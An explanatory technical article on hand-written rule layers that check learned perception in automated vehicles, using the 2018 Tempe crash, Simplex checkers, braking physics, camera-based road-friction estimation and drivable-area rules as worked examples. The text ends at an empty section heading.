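# Rule-based safety envelopes around learned perception in automated driving

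## What a rule layer does and where it sits in the vehicle

An automated vehicle turns sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands for all or part of a trip. It relies heavily on learned perception, which uses models trained on examples to describe the road and the objects on it from camera, radar or lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light). These models do well on ordinary scenes, but nobody can guarantee that they will work on every unusual one. Developers therefore add a rule layer, which is hand-written, deterministic code that checks, corrects or overrules the models' output before the vehicle acts. The safety envelope is the set of vehicle states or commands that the rule layer permits at a given moment.

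Commercial vehicles use the arrangement in different forms. NVIDIA, which supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, runs a learned system for the core driving in parallel with a "classical" safety stack. The robotaxi company Waymo has a separate onboard layer that checks every path its driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo calls that layer AI-based, however, so it is not strictly a rule layer, and the distinction between learned and hand-written safety code is less clear in practice than in theory.

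### One obstacle, from sensor to brake

Driving software is usually a pipeline. Perception turns raw sensor data into objects with a position, a speed and a class. Prediction estimates each object's future path, planning chooses a path and speed for the vehicle, and control converts the plan into commands for the steering and brakes.

The best-documented case of a single obstacle passing through all these stages is a fatal crash. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (about 20 m/s), and the system classified her as a vehicle. Less than half a second later, the lidar detected an object and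 the system changed the label to "other", its class for unknown objects. Over the following seconds, the label changed several more times between vehicle, other and bicycle.

The system tracked something at that spot until the crash, so the changing label need not have mattered much without the fixed rules in the prediction stage. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history, which showed that the woman was moving across the lanes. It treated an object labelled "other" as static, and did not count it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. It could assign a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane the default goal of travelling along that lane. The software therefore predicted that the woman would either stay still or move alongside the car, which gave the planning stage no reason to brake for her.

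At 1.2 seconds before impact, her predicted path lay fully in the car's own lane, and it was too late to steer around her. Two further rules then limited the braking. Uber's design defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while the system verified the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told the investigators that it had added this pause because it feared false alarms. After the pause, the software could brake up to its limit only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Full braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the car began to slow gradually and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down until about a second before the crash. Uber's design also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted system for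 avoiding collisions with pedestrians during automated testing.

These rules all worked as intended. Being simple and deterministic makes code possible to analyse, but does not make it safe. Uber has since changed the rules so that the software keeps an object's tracking history when its label changes, and brakes to soften a collision it cannot prevent.

A rule layer can act on such a pipeline at four points:

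- **Perception output.** A rule can require that anything solid in the way counts as an obstacle, whatever its label. This is roughly the idea of the research design that Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, built on lidar geometry.
- **The stated safe distance.** A formula fixes the gap that the vehicle must keep at its current speed, and the planner has to respect it.
- **The planned path.** A rule tests the whole path for collisions, and for turns or accelerations that the vehicle cannot perform.
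- **The final command.** A rule limits the numbers that go to the steering, throttle and brakes.

A rule layer at the end of the pipeline can check every command, whichever stage made the mistake, but it has only a few numbers to work with instead of the full scene. A limiter on the final command would have let the Tempe car continue at a steady 44 mph, because the command itself was normal. The command was wrong because there was a person on the road, and only a rule with access to objects or raw sensor data can test for that.

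A rule layer can check the software's work before the final command only if the software produces intermediate outputs that the rules can use. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that covers perception, prediction and path generation, but keeps objects and road elements as explicit outputs, partly so that onboard software can validate the result. If a model went straight from pixels to steering angles, a rule layer could check only the final command.

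### Gating, correcting and overriding

Rules differ in where they act and in what they do to an output. Autoware, an open-source software package for automated driving, contains an example of each kind.

A gate lets an output through, blocks it or sends it to another stage. Autoware's *Planning Validator* does this for the planned path. When a path fails the checks, the module can publish the last valid path instead, with or without a soft stop. By default, it publishes the invalid path unchanged and only reports the error, so it doesn't block invalid paths unless the user changes the settings.

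Correction changes a value and keeps the rest of the command. In Autoware, the interface clamps any command that exceeds a physical limit of the vehicle, so a request for too much steering becomes a request for the maximum. Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate* applies similar limits to speed, acceleration, steering angle and steering rate just before the command leaves the software. It also acts as a gate by selecting which of several sources (the planner, a remote operator or the emergency handler) may command the vehicle. According to its documentation, the limits are meant to remove abnormal values, not to smooth the ride. If they are active often, something upstream probably needs tuning.

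When a rule layer overrides the learned output, it discards that output and substitutes its own action, called a fallback. For example, a vehicle that follows the Autoware interface performs an emergency stop if commands arrive too infrequently for its current speed.

All three carry risks. After a gate closes, the vehicle needs a sensible fallback, and the last valid path is out of date within moments. A clamped steering command may no longer fit the bend the planner computed it for. An emergency stop leaves the car stationary in a traffic lane.

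### Missed objects and false alarms

Perception can miss a real obstacle (a false negative) or report one that does not exist (a false alarm, or false positive). Bansal and colleagues surveyed fatal crashes under automated control and found four with public investigation reports. The system did not detect a truck in one, a white semi-trailer in another and a crash attenuator (the cushion in front of a roadside barrier) in a third. The fourth was the Tempe crash. Missed objects are clearly the more dangerous error, since a car that brakes for nothing seldom kills anyone. For the same reason, a survey of fatal crashes will tend to find missed objects, and this one covers only four cases.

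A typical detector gives every candidate object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software keeps only those above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the system misses a pedestrian in poor light who scores 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, the system reports her, but it also reports a cloud of exhaust that scores 0.35. Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Reducing both at once takes a better detector or a second source of evidence that makes different errors.

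False alarms also add up quickly. A detector that processes ten frames a second processes 36,000 an hour, so if one frame in 100,000 contains a false obstacle, the vehicle will detect one about every three hours of driving. If each led to hard braking, passengers and following drivers would not tolerate it for long. The one-second pause in Uber's software was an attempt to deal with false alarms, and it shows how guarding against them can weaken protection against real obstacles.

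### Why testing leaves rare cases open

Without a rule layer, developers would have to train the model on more data and test it until the errors were gone, which is difficult because roads are an open world. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, start from the operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions for which developers design a driving function. Engineers can describe this domain in broad terms, such as intersections, rain or traffic lights, but they cannot specify every combination of colour, texture and lighting that may reach a camera, because the combinations are practically infinite. Any data set is a finite sample, and some kinds of object appear in it so rarely that the model never learns them well.

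Abrecht and colleagues point out that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent one with mild consequences, whereas standard training gives every example the same weight. In some domains the distribution also has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of unusual events falls off too slowly to neglect. The domain also changes over time. Many data sets contain no electric scooters, so a detector trained on them would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian, which is an important error because scooter riders move faster.

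High mileage is weaker evidence of safety than one might expect. If a fleet drives 200 million miles without a certain kind of accident, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials) lets us conclude with 95% confidence only that such accidents happen less than once in about 67 million miles. Even that assumes that the software and the roads stay the same throughout. Waymo, which has driven this distance, considers it impossible to find every edge case on the road and relies heavily on simulation. The company doesn't expect larger models to solve this problem either. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says that even the best of these models still hallucinate.

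### Why a check can be simpler than the thing it checks

The case for a rule layer is that testing an answer is often much easier than producing it. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains this with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify, and a slow one, bubble sort, that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item, and then test whether the result is in order. For a list of 1,000 items, the test takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort can take about 500,000. If the fast program returns a wrong answer or runs out of time, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and the delay has a known limit.

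Unlike the sorting of a list, the correctness of a steering command often can't be tested. Sha proposes a weaker test, which checks whether the vehicle, after carrying out the command, would still be in a state from which a simple controller could keep it stable. If it might not be, the system rejects the command. Otherwise, the system accepts it. This check guarantees a minimum of safety but doesn't assess how well the vehicle drives.

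This is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). It has a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple high-assurance controller, and logic that switches to the simple controller when the system nears the edge of what that controller can handle. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, described it as a general technique for keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. Under normal control, the aircraft should stay within the envelope that the secondary controller can stabilise.

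Engineers of automated vehicles more often speak of a "doer/checker" pair. The doer is the complex part that drives. The checker is a smaller part, developed to a stricter standard, that can stop the doer's output from reaching the vehicle. In the simplest version, the checker only shuts the doer down. A car at speed also needs a fallback, so in practice the pair resembles Simplex.

The doer/checker pattern works only if the doer cannot override the checker. If it can, a fault in the doer can disable the protection, so the doer needs the same rigour as the checker. Allowing overrides is tempting because simple checkers are cautious. A checker that requires a wide margin around every obstacle is easy to verify, but it also keeps the vehicle out of narrow alleys it could get through. Permitting more manoeuvres requires a more complex checker, which is harder to verify.

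### The braking distance and what it depends on

Most envelopes in driving contain one piece of school physics. A vehicle that moves at speed *v* and brakes at constant deceleration *a* stops after *v*/*a* seconds. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it covers a distance of

*d* = *v*² / (2*a*).

A vehicle braking from 20 m/s (72 km/h) at 5 m/s² travels 400/10, or 40 m, before it stops, plus 20 m for every second of reaction time. Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance.

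The formula can be applied to the Tempe crash. According to the NTSB, the car was about 243 feet (74 m) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, travelling at almost exactly 20 m/s. Moderate braking at 5 m/s² would have stopped it with more than 30 m to spare. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the recorded speeds imply that about 22 m remained. That was too little for a stop at Uber's limit of 7 m/s², which would have taken about 27 m.

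The formula also gives the highest speed at which a vehicle can still stop in time, given its available deceleration and the distance within which it can reliably detect an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues derive speed limits for their design this way.

The arithmetic is exact, but its inputs are uncertain. The deceleration *a* cannot exceed about *μ* times gravity, where the friction coefficient *μ* is the ratio of the greatest tyre force to the load on the tyre. Braking at 5 m/s² needs a *μ* of about 0.5, which the tyres may not provide on a slippery road. The distance to the obstacle is also measured, so a rule depends on sensors just as a learned model does. If dirt or fog hides a pedestrian from the lidar, a rule that relies on the same lidar treats the road as clear. This is a shared failure, in which one cause defeats both the model and its check. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond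 and colleagues, 2021) proposed a design for automated cars in which the trusted base, the parts that must work for the safety guarantee to hold, therefore includes the sensor hardware, the low-level control and the actuators along with the monitor.

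## Estimating road surface and grip in two stages

The braking formula needs a value for the friction coefficient *μ*, but ordinary cars have no sensor that measures it, so engineers estimate it directly or indirectly. Direct methods use tyre slip. A tyre that transmits force always slips slightly, and the amount of slip at a given force depends on the grip. Roychowdhury, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Models for Road Surface and Friction Estimation using Front-Camera Images*, point out that such estimates are reliable only once the vehicle comes close to the limit of its grip, which rarely happens in normal driving. Indirect methods infer friction from how the road looks, usually with a front camera. They work before the car reaches the slippery stretch, but surfaces that look alike can differ greatly in grip.

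Roychowdhury and colleagues, most of whom worked at Volvo Cars, combined a learned image classifier with a short hand-written rule. The design is several years old and its networks are small by current standards, but it is still worth studying because the paper gives the whole rule, including its thresholds, so readers can work out what it does in a given case.

### From camera image to friction class

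In stage 1, a neural network sorts the whole camera image into one of four classes: dry, wet, slush, and snow or ice. SqueezeNet, a compact network with about 730,000 parameters, was the most accurate of those that Roychowdhury and colleagues compared. It classified 97.4% of 1,550 test images correctly and took 4 milliseconds per image. The network gives each class a probability, and the software picks the most probable class. If that class is "dry", the software rates the road as high friction and stops. All other images go on to stage 2.

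The researchers found that one of their networks used the texture of the sky and the surroundings as well as that of the road. These are reasonable cues, since grey skies and white verges often go with slippery roads, but the network may therefore classify an icy patch under a clear sky as dry.

Stage 2 analyses only the lane. The software converts that part of the image into a bird's-eye view reaching up to 50 m ahead and divides it into five columns and three rows. The columns are narrow enough to separate the two wheel tracks from the strips beside them. For each of the 15 patches, a logistic regression (a statistical model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability) estimates the probability that the patch is snow. It uses 26 measures of colour and texture, and the researchers trained it on 400 patches of dry asphalt and 400 of fresh snow.

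The hand-written rule then averages the three snow probabilities in each column and goes through these cases in order:

1. If at least two columns average 0.05 or less, friction is high.
2. Otherwise, if at least two columns average between 0.05 and 0.12, friction is medium.
3. Otherwise, friction is low.

The rule treats two clear columns as two ploughed tracks, one for the left wheels and one for the right. It is strict along the lane, because a single patch with a snow probability of 0.5 raises its column's average to at least 0.17, which is too high for the column to count as clear or even medium.

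### Running the rule by hand

The rule is much less strict across the lane. The table shows it applied to three invented lanes, with the third shown before and after one track dries. The wheels run in columns 2 and 4.

| Lane | Column averages, left to right | Friction class |
|---|---|---|
| Ploughed wheel tracks | 0.70, 0.03, 0.40, 0.04, 0.80 | High |
| Snowy wheel tracks, clear strips beside them | 0.02, 0.70, 0.04, 0.60, 0.80 | High |
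| Traces of snow in both wheel tracks | 0.50, 0.08, 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | Medium |
| The same lane after the left track has dried | 0.50, 0.03, 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | Low |

The rule gives the intended result for the ploughed lane. In the second lane, all four wheels run on snow, but the rule still returns high friction because it counts clear columns regardless of their position. This error is dangerous because the vehicle would assume grip it doesn't have.

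In the third lane, drying one track lowers the rating from medium to low, because the dried column is no longer in the range for medium and one clear column is too few for high. An unnecessary "low" only causes delay, but the same flaw raises the rating from low to medium if a little snow falls on the dried track, although the road has become more slippery.

Both flaws are easy to fix. The rule could check only the columns that the wheels will use, and the medium case could count every column at 0.12 or below, including the clear ones. More snow could then never raise the rating. The rule is simple enough to examine on paper, unlike SqueezeNet, which has 730,000 parameters.

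Wet roads are a harder problem because stage 1 sends them to stage 2, where the patch model distinguishes only dry asphalt from fresh snow. A rain-soaked road has no snow on it, so the model may well give it low snow probabilities, and the rule would then return high friction. Roychowdhury and colleagues state that they designed stage 2 for mixtures of dry asphalt and snow. Ice is a similar problem because they meant to recognise it by intermediate snow probabilities but didn't train the patch model on any ice.

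### How much the test results prove

The 97.4% accuracy for stage 1 probably overstates how well the network would do on new roads. The images came from 48 YouTube videos, with more than a second between frames. Roychowdhury and colleagues treated each frame as an independent sample, using 70% for training and 30% for testing, and don't mention keeping all frames from one video on the same side of the split. If they didn't, the network trained on near-copies of many test images, since a road seldom changes much within a few seconds. With a smaller set of 400 training and 400 test images, SqueezeNet's accuracy fell to 88.3%, although the shortage of training data may explain part of the drop.

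Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to errors with very different consequences. If the network classifies a dry road as wet, the image still goes through stage 2. But if it classifies an icy road as dry, the system labels the image high friction and applies no further rules to it. Roychowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They report that the network recognised 97% of the dry images, but not how many slippery roads it classified as dry, which is the most important figure for safety.

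For stage 2, the paper reports an accuracy of 89.5% (102 correct) on 114 images of roads with both snow and dry asphalt. Of these, 100 belonged to the low-friction class, 6 to medium and 8 to high. A program that always answered "low" would therefore have been right on 100 images, or 87.7%. The difference of two images is far too small to show that the rule can tell the classes apart. Always answering "low" would also never have rated a slippery road as safe, whereas some of the rule's 12 errors may have done so. The paper doesn't report how many of those errors overestimated grip.

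The test also involved no friction measurements. Two experts labelled the images by eye, so the accuracy measures how often the software agreed with people looking at photographs. Later research has better labels. *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features* (2024) labelled 48,791 images from roadside cameras with friction readings of 0.09 to 0.82 from optical sensors at nearby weather stations. Its model predicts a number on that scale instead of a class. However, the cameras were fixed, while a camera behind the windscreen of a moving car is subject to blur, dirt and a constantly changing view.

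### A classifier written by hand

Stage 2 is hand-written and deterministic, but it is the last part of the classifier and hardly a safety check. A check would test the network's riskiest output, "dry road", which is the one output stage 2 never receives. Stage 2 also depends on the same camera as stage 1 and on a second learned model, so glare or a dirty windscreen can cause errors in both stages. Roychowdhury and colleagues chose a rule because they had too few images, and too uneven a mix of classes, to train a model for this step.

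The "dry" exit is the gate in this design, and it fails unsafely because the vehicle may receive the most permissive answer when the network is wrong or unsure. With four classes, an image can exit as dry when the network assigns dry a probability of 40%, even if snow or ice has 35%.

A fail-safe gate would default to low friction and allow a higher rating only on good evidence. It could require a high probability for "dry", such as 99%, and send everything else to stage 2. Because neural networks are often confident when they are wrong, the gate should also require evidence from outside the camera, such as a temperature well above freezing and a sensor that detects no water on the road. Stage 2 could run on every image, with the vehicle using the lower of the two ratings, but its patch model would first have to learn what wet and icy roads look like.

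If the image is too dark to use or the sources disagree, the vehicle should assume low friction. It should lower the rating at once but raise it only after several seconds of consistent evidence. Models that estimate their own uncertainty could help. *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation* (2023) describes a model for winter roads that gives a range of likely values, and a cautious gate would use the lower end of that range.

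All this slows the car down. SqueezeNet failed to recognise about 3% of the dry images, and a stricter threshold would reject more. At one image per second, that is about 110 false warnings per hour of driving on dry roads, so the software has to combine images over time and reduce speed gently.

### Turning friction into a speed cap

The most direct use of a friction estimate is to limit speed. Braking at the limit of grip gives a deceleration of *μg*, where *g* is 9.81 m/s². Putting this into the braking formula and solving for speed gives

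*v* = √(2*μgd*),

where *d* is the length of road ahead that the vehicle knows to be clear and whose surface it has assessed. Roychowdhury and colleagues attach no numbers to their three classes, but 0.8 is a reasonable value for dry asphalt, 0.3 for packed snow and 0.1 for smooth ice. The table gives the cap for 50 m of known road.

| *μ* | Speed cap, no reaction time | Speed cap, one second of reaction time |
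|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 28 m/s (101 km/h) | 21 m/s (76 km/h) |
| 0.3 | 17 m/s (62 km/h) | 14 m/s (52 km/h) |
| 0.1 | 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 9 m/s (32 km/h) |

The cap only ensures that the car can stop for something stationary within the known stretch. Keeping a safe distance from moving traffic needs further rules.

Errors in the friction class can lead to much longer stopping distances. If the software rates an icy road with a *μ* of 0.1 as high friction and the car is travelling at 28 m/s, it needs 400 m to stop instead of 50 m. After the first 50 m of full braking, it is still moving at 26 m/s. Even a correct warning can come late. If the software detects ice 50 m ahead while the car is travelling at 28 m/s on dry asphalt, the car must slow to 10 m/s before it reaches the ice. This takes a deceleration of 6.9 m/s², close to the 7.8 m/s² that dry asphalt allows. A speed cap therefore has to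 take effect before the slippery stretch begins, and the camera's range for judging the surface limits how early it can do so.

The cap also assumes that each class has a known friction value. Gelotte (2023) tested that assumption in a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Vehicle Road Grip Estimation using a Front-facing Camera and Temperature Readings*. He gave each of five surface classes its own curve relating tyre slip to friction, used the curves to predict braking distances, and compared the predictions with stops measured on a proving ground. On slightly damp asphalt at 100 km/h, he predicted 39 m and measured 44 m. On gravel at 80 km/h, he predicted 42 m and measured an average of 62.5 m.

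The gravel predictions correspond to a *μ* of 0.6, but the car decelerated at only about 0.42 times gravity. Gelotte suggests that his curve did not match the loose gravel on the test track. With 50 m of known road, lowering *μ* from 0.6 to 0.42 reduces the allowed speed from 24 m/s to 20 m/s. A single typical value per class is therefore too optimistic for a speed cap, even when the software recognises the class correctly. The cap should use a value near the bottom of the measured range for that class.

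### Checking the camera against other sources

Gelotte also built a rule layer that comes closer to a real check than Volvo's stage 2. One SqueezeNet classifies the lane between 5 and 15 m ahead as dry asphalt, wet asphalt, gravel, snow or ice. Another checks the full image for snow. A hand-written "arbiter" compares their results with the outside temperature and the pavement type that Swedish road databases list for the car's position. It returns a surface class and a flag indicating whether the sources agree.

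The networks needed such help. On recorded images, the lane network averaged 78% accuracy across the five classes, but it recognised only 42% of the snow images and classified 34% of them as wet asphalt. When Gelotte replayed a recorded drive on a gravel road, the classification changed from gravel to dry asphalt as the car sped up, probably because the training set contained few blurred images of gravel. He did not see this on the proving ground. If it occurs in practice, the software will overestimate grip at higher speeds.

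It is unclear whether the arbiter improved classification. With it, the system classified dry asphalt correctly 86% of the time on the proving ground, and gravel 89% of the time. On recorded images, the lane network alone had reached 85% and 91%. The two tests used different roads, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign of a large gain. Gelotte recorded too few internal signals to determine which errors the arbiter had corrected.

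The most revealing test was on a track of smooth basalt tiles, which sprinklers kept wet to imitate ice. The system classified the tiles as wet asphalt and predicted braking distances that were far too short. The car needed 226 m to stop from 85 km/h, whereas the formula gives 41 m with a *μ* of 0.7, a plausible value for wet asphalt. The networks had no training images of such tiles. The temperature rule could not correct the error either, because the arbiter discards "snow" above a certain temperature and the air was at 14 °C. That rule removes false alarms on warm days, but it assumes that a warm road is not as slippery as a snowy one, which can be false on tiles, oil or wet leaves.

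Outside evidence must also arrive in time. Searching the national road database took 5 seconds when the data covered the municipality of Gothenburg, and a car at 80 km/h travels 111 m in that time. Restricting the data to one district cut the search to 0.12 seconds. Gelotte recommends replacing the simple agreement flag with several quality levels, so that functions such as cruise control could switch to a safe mode when the data are uncertain.

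A sensor that responds to the physical state of the surface would be a more independent check than a map. Gelotte describes an optical device by the Swedish company RoadEye that shines two wavelengths of infrared light on the road. Water absorbs light most strongly at 1,450 nanometres and ice at 1,550, so the two reflections show how much of each is present. The device would distinguish ice from water when a camera image is ambiguous, although dirt can block it too.

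### Combining the camera with the tyres

The tyres also provide evidence of grip. This evidence is more direct than the camera's, but it covers only the road already under the car. A combined system can use the camera's surface class to estimate grip on the road ahead, then correct the estimate once the wheels reach that surface.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Complex Road Surface Parameter Estimation Method Based on the Fusion Framework*, built such a system for off-road vehicles. A visual classifier labels the ground ahead. A second component estimates the ground's properties using a model of the forces between wheel and ground. It updates this estimate continuously with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a model's prediction with noisy measurements. The system merges the two sources at several points, from the raw data to the final decision. In tests with a real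 vehicle, it reduced the average estimation error by 8.5% and adapted 40% faster when the surface changed.

The faster adaptation matters more for safety than the modest gain in accuracy, because a vehicle is most at risk just after the surface changes. An average can also hide the rare large errors that cause crashes. The system estimates properties of soft, unpaved ground, where the main dangers are sinking in and rolling over, so the results don't show that it would recognise black ice on a motorway.

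In road cars, the tyres still provide little information about grip during gentle driving. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (2026) addresses this by sorting roads into two classes, using signals that production cars already record while cruising. This classification is coarse, but it could be enough to block a false "dry" reading from the camera.

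Anti-lock brakes normally react only after a wheel has begun to slip. In an earlier study, Šabanovič and colleagues (2020) used a retrained SqueezeNet to identify the road surface in advance from camera images and passed the result to a rule-based brake controller. According to Gelotte's summary, the classifier reached 96% for surface type and 92% for surface condition, and stopping distances fell by 18%. He adds that the comparison was with the brakes of a Toyota Prius built between 2003 and 2009, and that anti-lock systems have improved since. The controller acts on the classifier's output without checking it, so its benefit depends on the classifier being right.

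### Weather gates in production cars

Manufacturers have so far avoided relying on fine estimates of grip by keeping automated driving out of bad weather. The best-documented example is Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT, a Level 3 system, which means that the car drives itself under limited conditions and the person at the wheel may look away but must take over on request. Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023) lists a road moisture sensor alongside the cameras, radar and lidar. Mercedes-Benz says the sensor sits in the wheel arch and detects water on the road.

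Before activation, the software checks the system, the route and the surroundings, and offers automated driving only if every condition is met. Dedicated sensors detect bad weather, and the software also monitors whether the other sensors still work well. If heavy rain, snow or fog prevents reliable perception, or if the road is icy, the driver cannot switch the system on. If the system is already active, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond in time, the car brakes to a controlled stop with its hazard lights on.

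This gate fails safe because automated driving is off by default and becomes available only when every condition holds, whereas Volvo's design accepts a high friction estimate from a single network. The fallback still depends on the road's grip. At a *μ* of 0.1, a car that detects ice only once it is driving on it at 40 mph (64 km/h) needs about 160 m to stop.

The gate does not require a dry road. Mercedes-Benz describes the operational design domain as fair weather, with the moisture sensor as one input among several. The permit that California DMV (2023) issued for the system excludes heavy rain, heavy fog, flooded roads and any weather found to affect the system's performance, but it does not list roads that are damp after a shower. It also limits the system to daylight and to speeds of up to 40 mph.

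The speed limit partly replaces a friction estimate. To stop from 40 mph within 50 m, ignoring reaction time, a car needs a *μ* of only 0.33, which even a very wet road usually provides. In Germany, Drive Pilot started with a limit of 60 km/h in 2022 and later reached 95 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Over the same 50 m, the increase raises the required *μ* from 0.28 to 0.71. A higher speed therefore leaves less room for error about the surface, unless the sensors can assess a longer stretch of road.

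These narrow conditions also made the system hard to sell. Auto.cz reports that Mercedes-Benz left DRIVE PILOT out of the revised S-Class and EQS in 2026, and that its chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, conceded that the system had come too early and offered customers too little benefit within its limits. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW does not offer its Level 3 system on the revised 7 Series and cites weak demand. Mercedes-Benz is working on a successor for speeds up to 130 km/h and more kinds of weather. At that speed, a car needs 83 m to stop at a *μ* of 0.8 and about 220 m at 0.3, so the new system would have to judge the surface, or assume worst-case grip, over more than four times the distance that Volvo's design covered.

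## Deciding which ground the vehicle may enter

Besides the grip of the road, an automated vehicle has to know its drivable area, which is the ground it can physically and legally enter. An empty oncoming lane is physically free, but a car may legally use it only in special cases, such as passing a parked van. *A System-driven Automatic Ground Truth Generation Method* (2022) therefore distinguishes free space, where a car could drive, from the corridor that the car may use.

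A learned network first estimates which ground the vehicle may enter. A rule layer then removes any ground the vehicle cannot or should not enter, and the planner must keep its paths within what remains.

### From camera image to top-down map

The network labels each pixel of the camera image as road or not road, usually by applying a threshold to a score, as object detectors do.

The planner works in metres, so the software has to convert the labelled image into a top-down map. The simplest method assumes that the road is flat. If the camera is at height *h* and a point on the road appears at an angle *θ* below the horizon, its distance is

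*d* = *h* / tan *θ*.

With a camera 1.5 m above the road, a point 30 m away appears 2.9° below the horizon. If the front of the car dips by half a degree under braking and the software ignores this, it calculates a distance of 36 m. If the car is braking for a kerb at the end of the road, the kerb then seems 6 m further away than it is.

Lidar avoids this error because it measures distance directly. *Navigation with Drivable Area Detection* (2023), a US patent application, describes a system that projects each lidar point into the camera image and gives it the label of the pixel it lands on. A single scan contains few points, so the system merges several scans, using wheel speeds and motion sensors to work out how far the car has moved. Where two cameras overlap and disagree about a point, the system keeps the label with the higher confidence. This is risky because the system can mark a point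 as drivable even when one camera has labelled it "vehicle". A safety rule would exclude the point if either camera labelled it as an obstacle.

The system also has to turn scattered lidar points into a solid area. *Real-Time Road Segmentation Using LiDAR Data Processing on an FPGA* (2017) finds the furthest road point in each direction, joins these points with a line and fills in everything up to that line. The filled area has a clean outline but can include obstacles. If the lidar detects road behind a box, the area covers the box too, even if the network labelled the box correctly. Stopping at the nearest non-road point in each direction would prevent this, but a single point wrongly labelled as non-road could then exclude a long stretch of drivable road.

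### Rules that remove ground

A connectivity rule starts from the cells under the vehicle and keeps only the road cells connected to them through other road cells. This removes isolated patches, such as the roof of a parked car that the network has labelled as road. But a single mislabelled cell can join such a patch to the road, so the rule is weak on its own.

A corridor rule keeps only the places where the vehicle fits, so it removes narrow gaps between bollards or parked cars. In a bend, the vehicle needs extra width because its rear wheels cut inside the front ones by about *L*²/(2*R*), where *L* is the distance between the axles and *R* is the turning radius. A car with 2.9 m between its axles needs about 0.4 m of extra width in a turn with a 10 m radius.

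The software can also subtract a margin along the edges, since the positions of the edge and the vehicle are both uncertain. If the estimated heading is wrong by half a degree, an edge 40 m away shifts sideways by 0.35 m, so the margin should grow with distance. A vehicle 2.2 m wide in a 3.5 m lane leaves little room for this margin, with only 0.65 m to spare on each side.

A limit on the height difference between neighbouring cells rejects steps such as kerbs, and a limit on slope rejects embankments. A fixed height limit can also reject drivable hills, because on a 15% slope the centres of neighbouring cells 1 m wide differ in height by 15 cm, as much as many kerbs. To avoid this, the software can use smaller cells, or fit a plane to the road and measure heights from it.

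Detailed maps store the edges of the road, so a map rule can exclude a cycle path or a forecourt that looks like road. When the map and the camera output differ, the cautious choice is to permit only the ground that both mark as drivable. At roadworks that move traffic onto the opposite carriageway, this may leave no permitted ground, and the car has to stop.

Combining the network's output over several frames removes brief errors. Michalke, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Where can I drive?*, averaged the output over the last three camera frames because windscreen wipers kept crossing the view. At 15 frames a second, this takes only 0.2 seconds, but it also delays the removal of ground that has just become unsafe. A stricter rule would accept a cell only if all three frames labelled it as road, which would remove ground immediately but restore it slowly. Neither rule helps with lasting errors,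 such as mistaking a gap in the kerb for road, because the network will probably make the same mistake in the next frame.

A range rule limits the area the vehicle may enter to the distance its sensors can currently cover reliably. This is necessary because the network labels every pixel, including distant ones blurred by fog. The range also limits speed, since the vehicle must be able to stop within it. With one second of reaction time and braking at 5 m/s², fog that cuts the range from 80 m to 40 m lowers the speed cap from about 85 km/h to 56 km/h.

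### A kerb opening on a small grid

An invented example shows how these rules work together. A street is 6 m wide and 20 m long, and a map divides it into 1 m cells. On the right is a planted strip, 2 m wide and 20 cm lower than the road. Rainwater drains into the strip through a 2 m long opening in the kerb. The network correctly labels all 120 road cells as road, but also the four cells behind the opening. In the part of the map below, R stands for road, X for a cell wrongly labelled as road, and a dot for a cell labelled as not road.

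```
13 m ahead   R R R R R R . .
12 m ahead   R R R R R R X X
11 m ahead   R R R R R R X X
10 m ahead   R R R R R R . .
```

Researchers usually score such a map by precision (the share of cells labelled road that are road) and recall (the share of road cells that the network labelled road). Precision is 120/124, or 96.8%, and recall is 100%. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 98.4%.

The connectivity rule alone keeps the four wrong cells because they touch the road. The height rule, which has a limit of 10 cm, detects a 20 cm step at the opening and breaks the connection, so the connectivity rule then removes all four cells. The corridor rule also removes them, because a 2.2 m wide vehicle cannot fit through a 2 m opening. Having both the height and corridor rules helps, because only the height rule would catch the error if the opening were 4 m long, and only the corridor rule would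 catch it if rain filled the strip to road level.

### Scoring the corridor instead of the pixels

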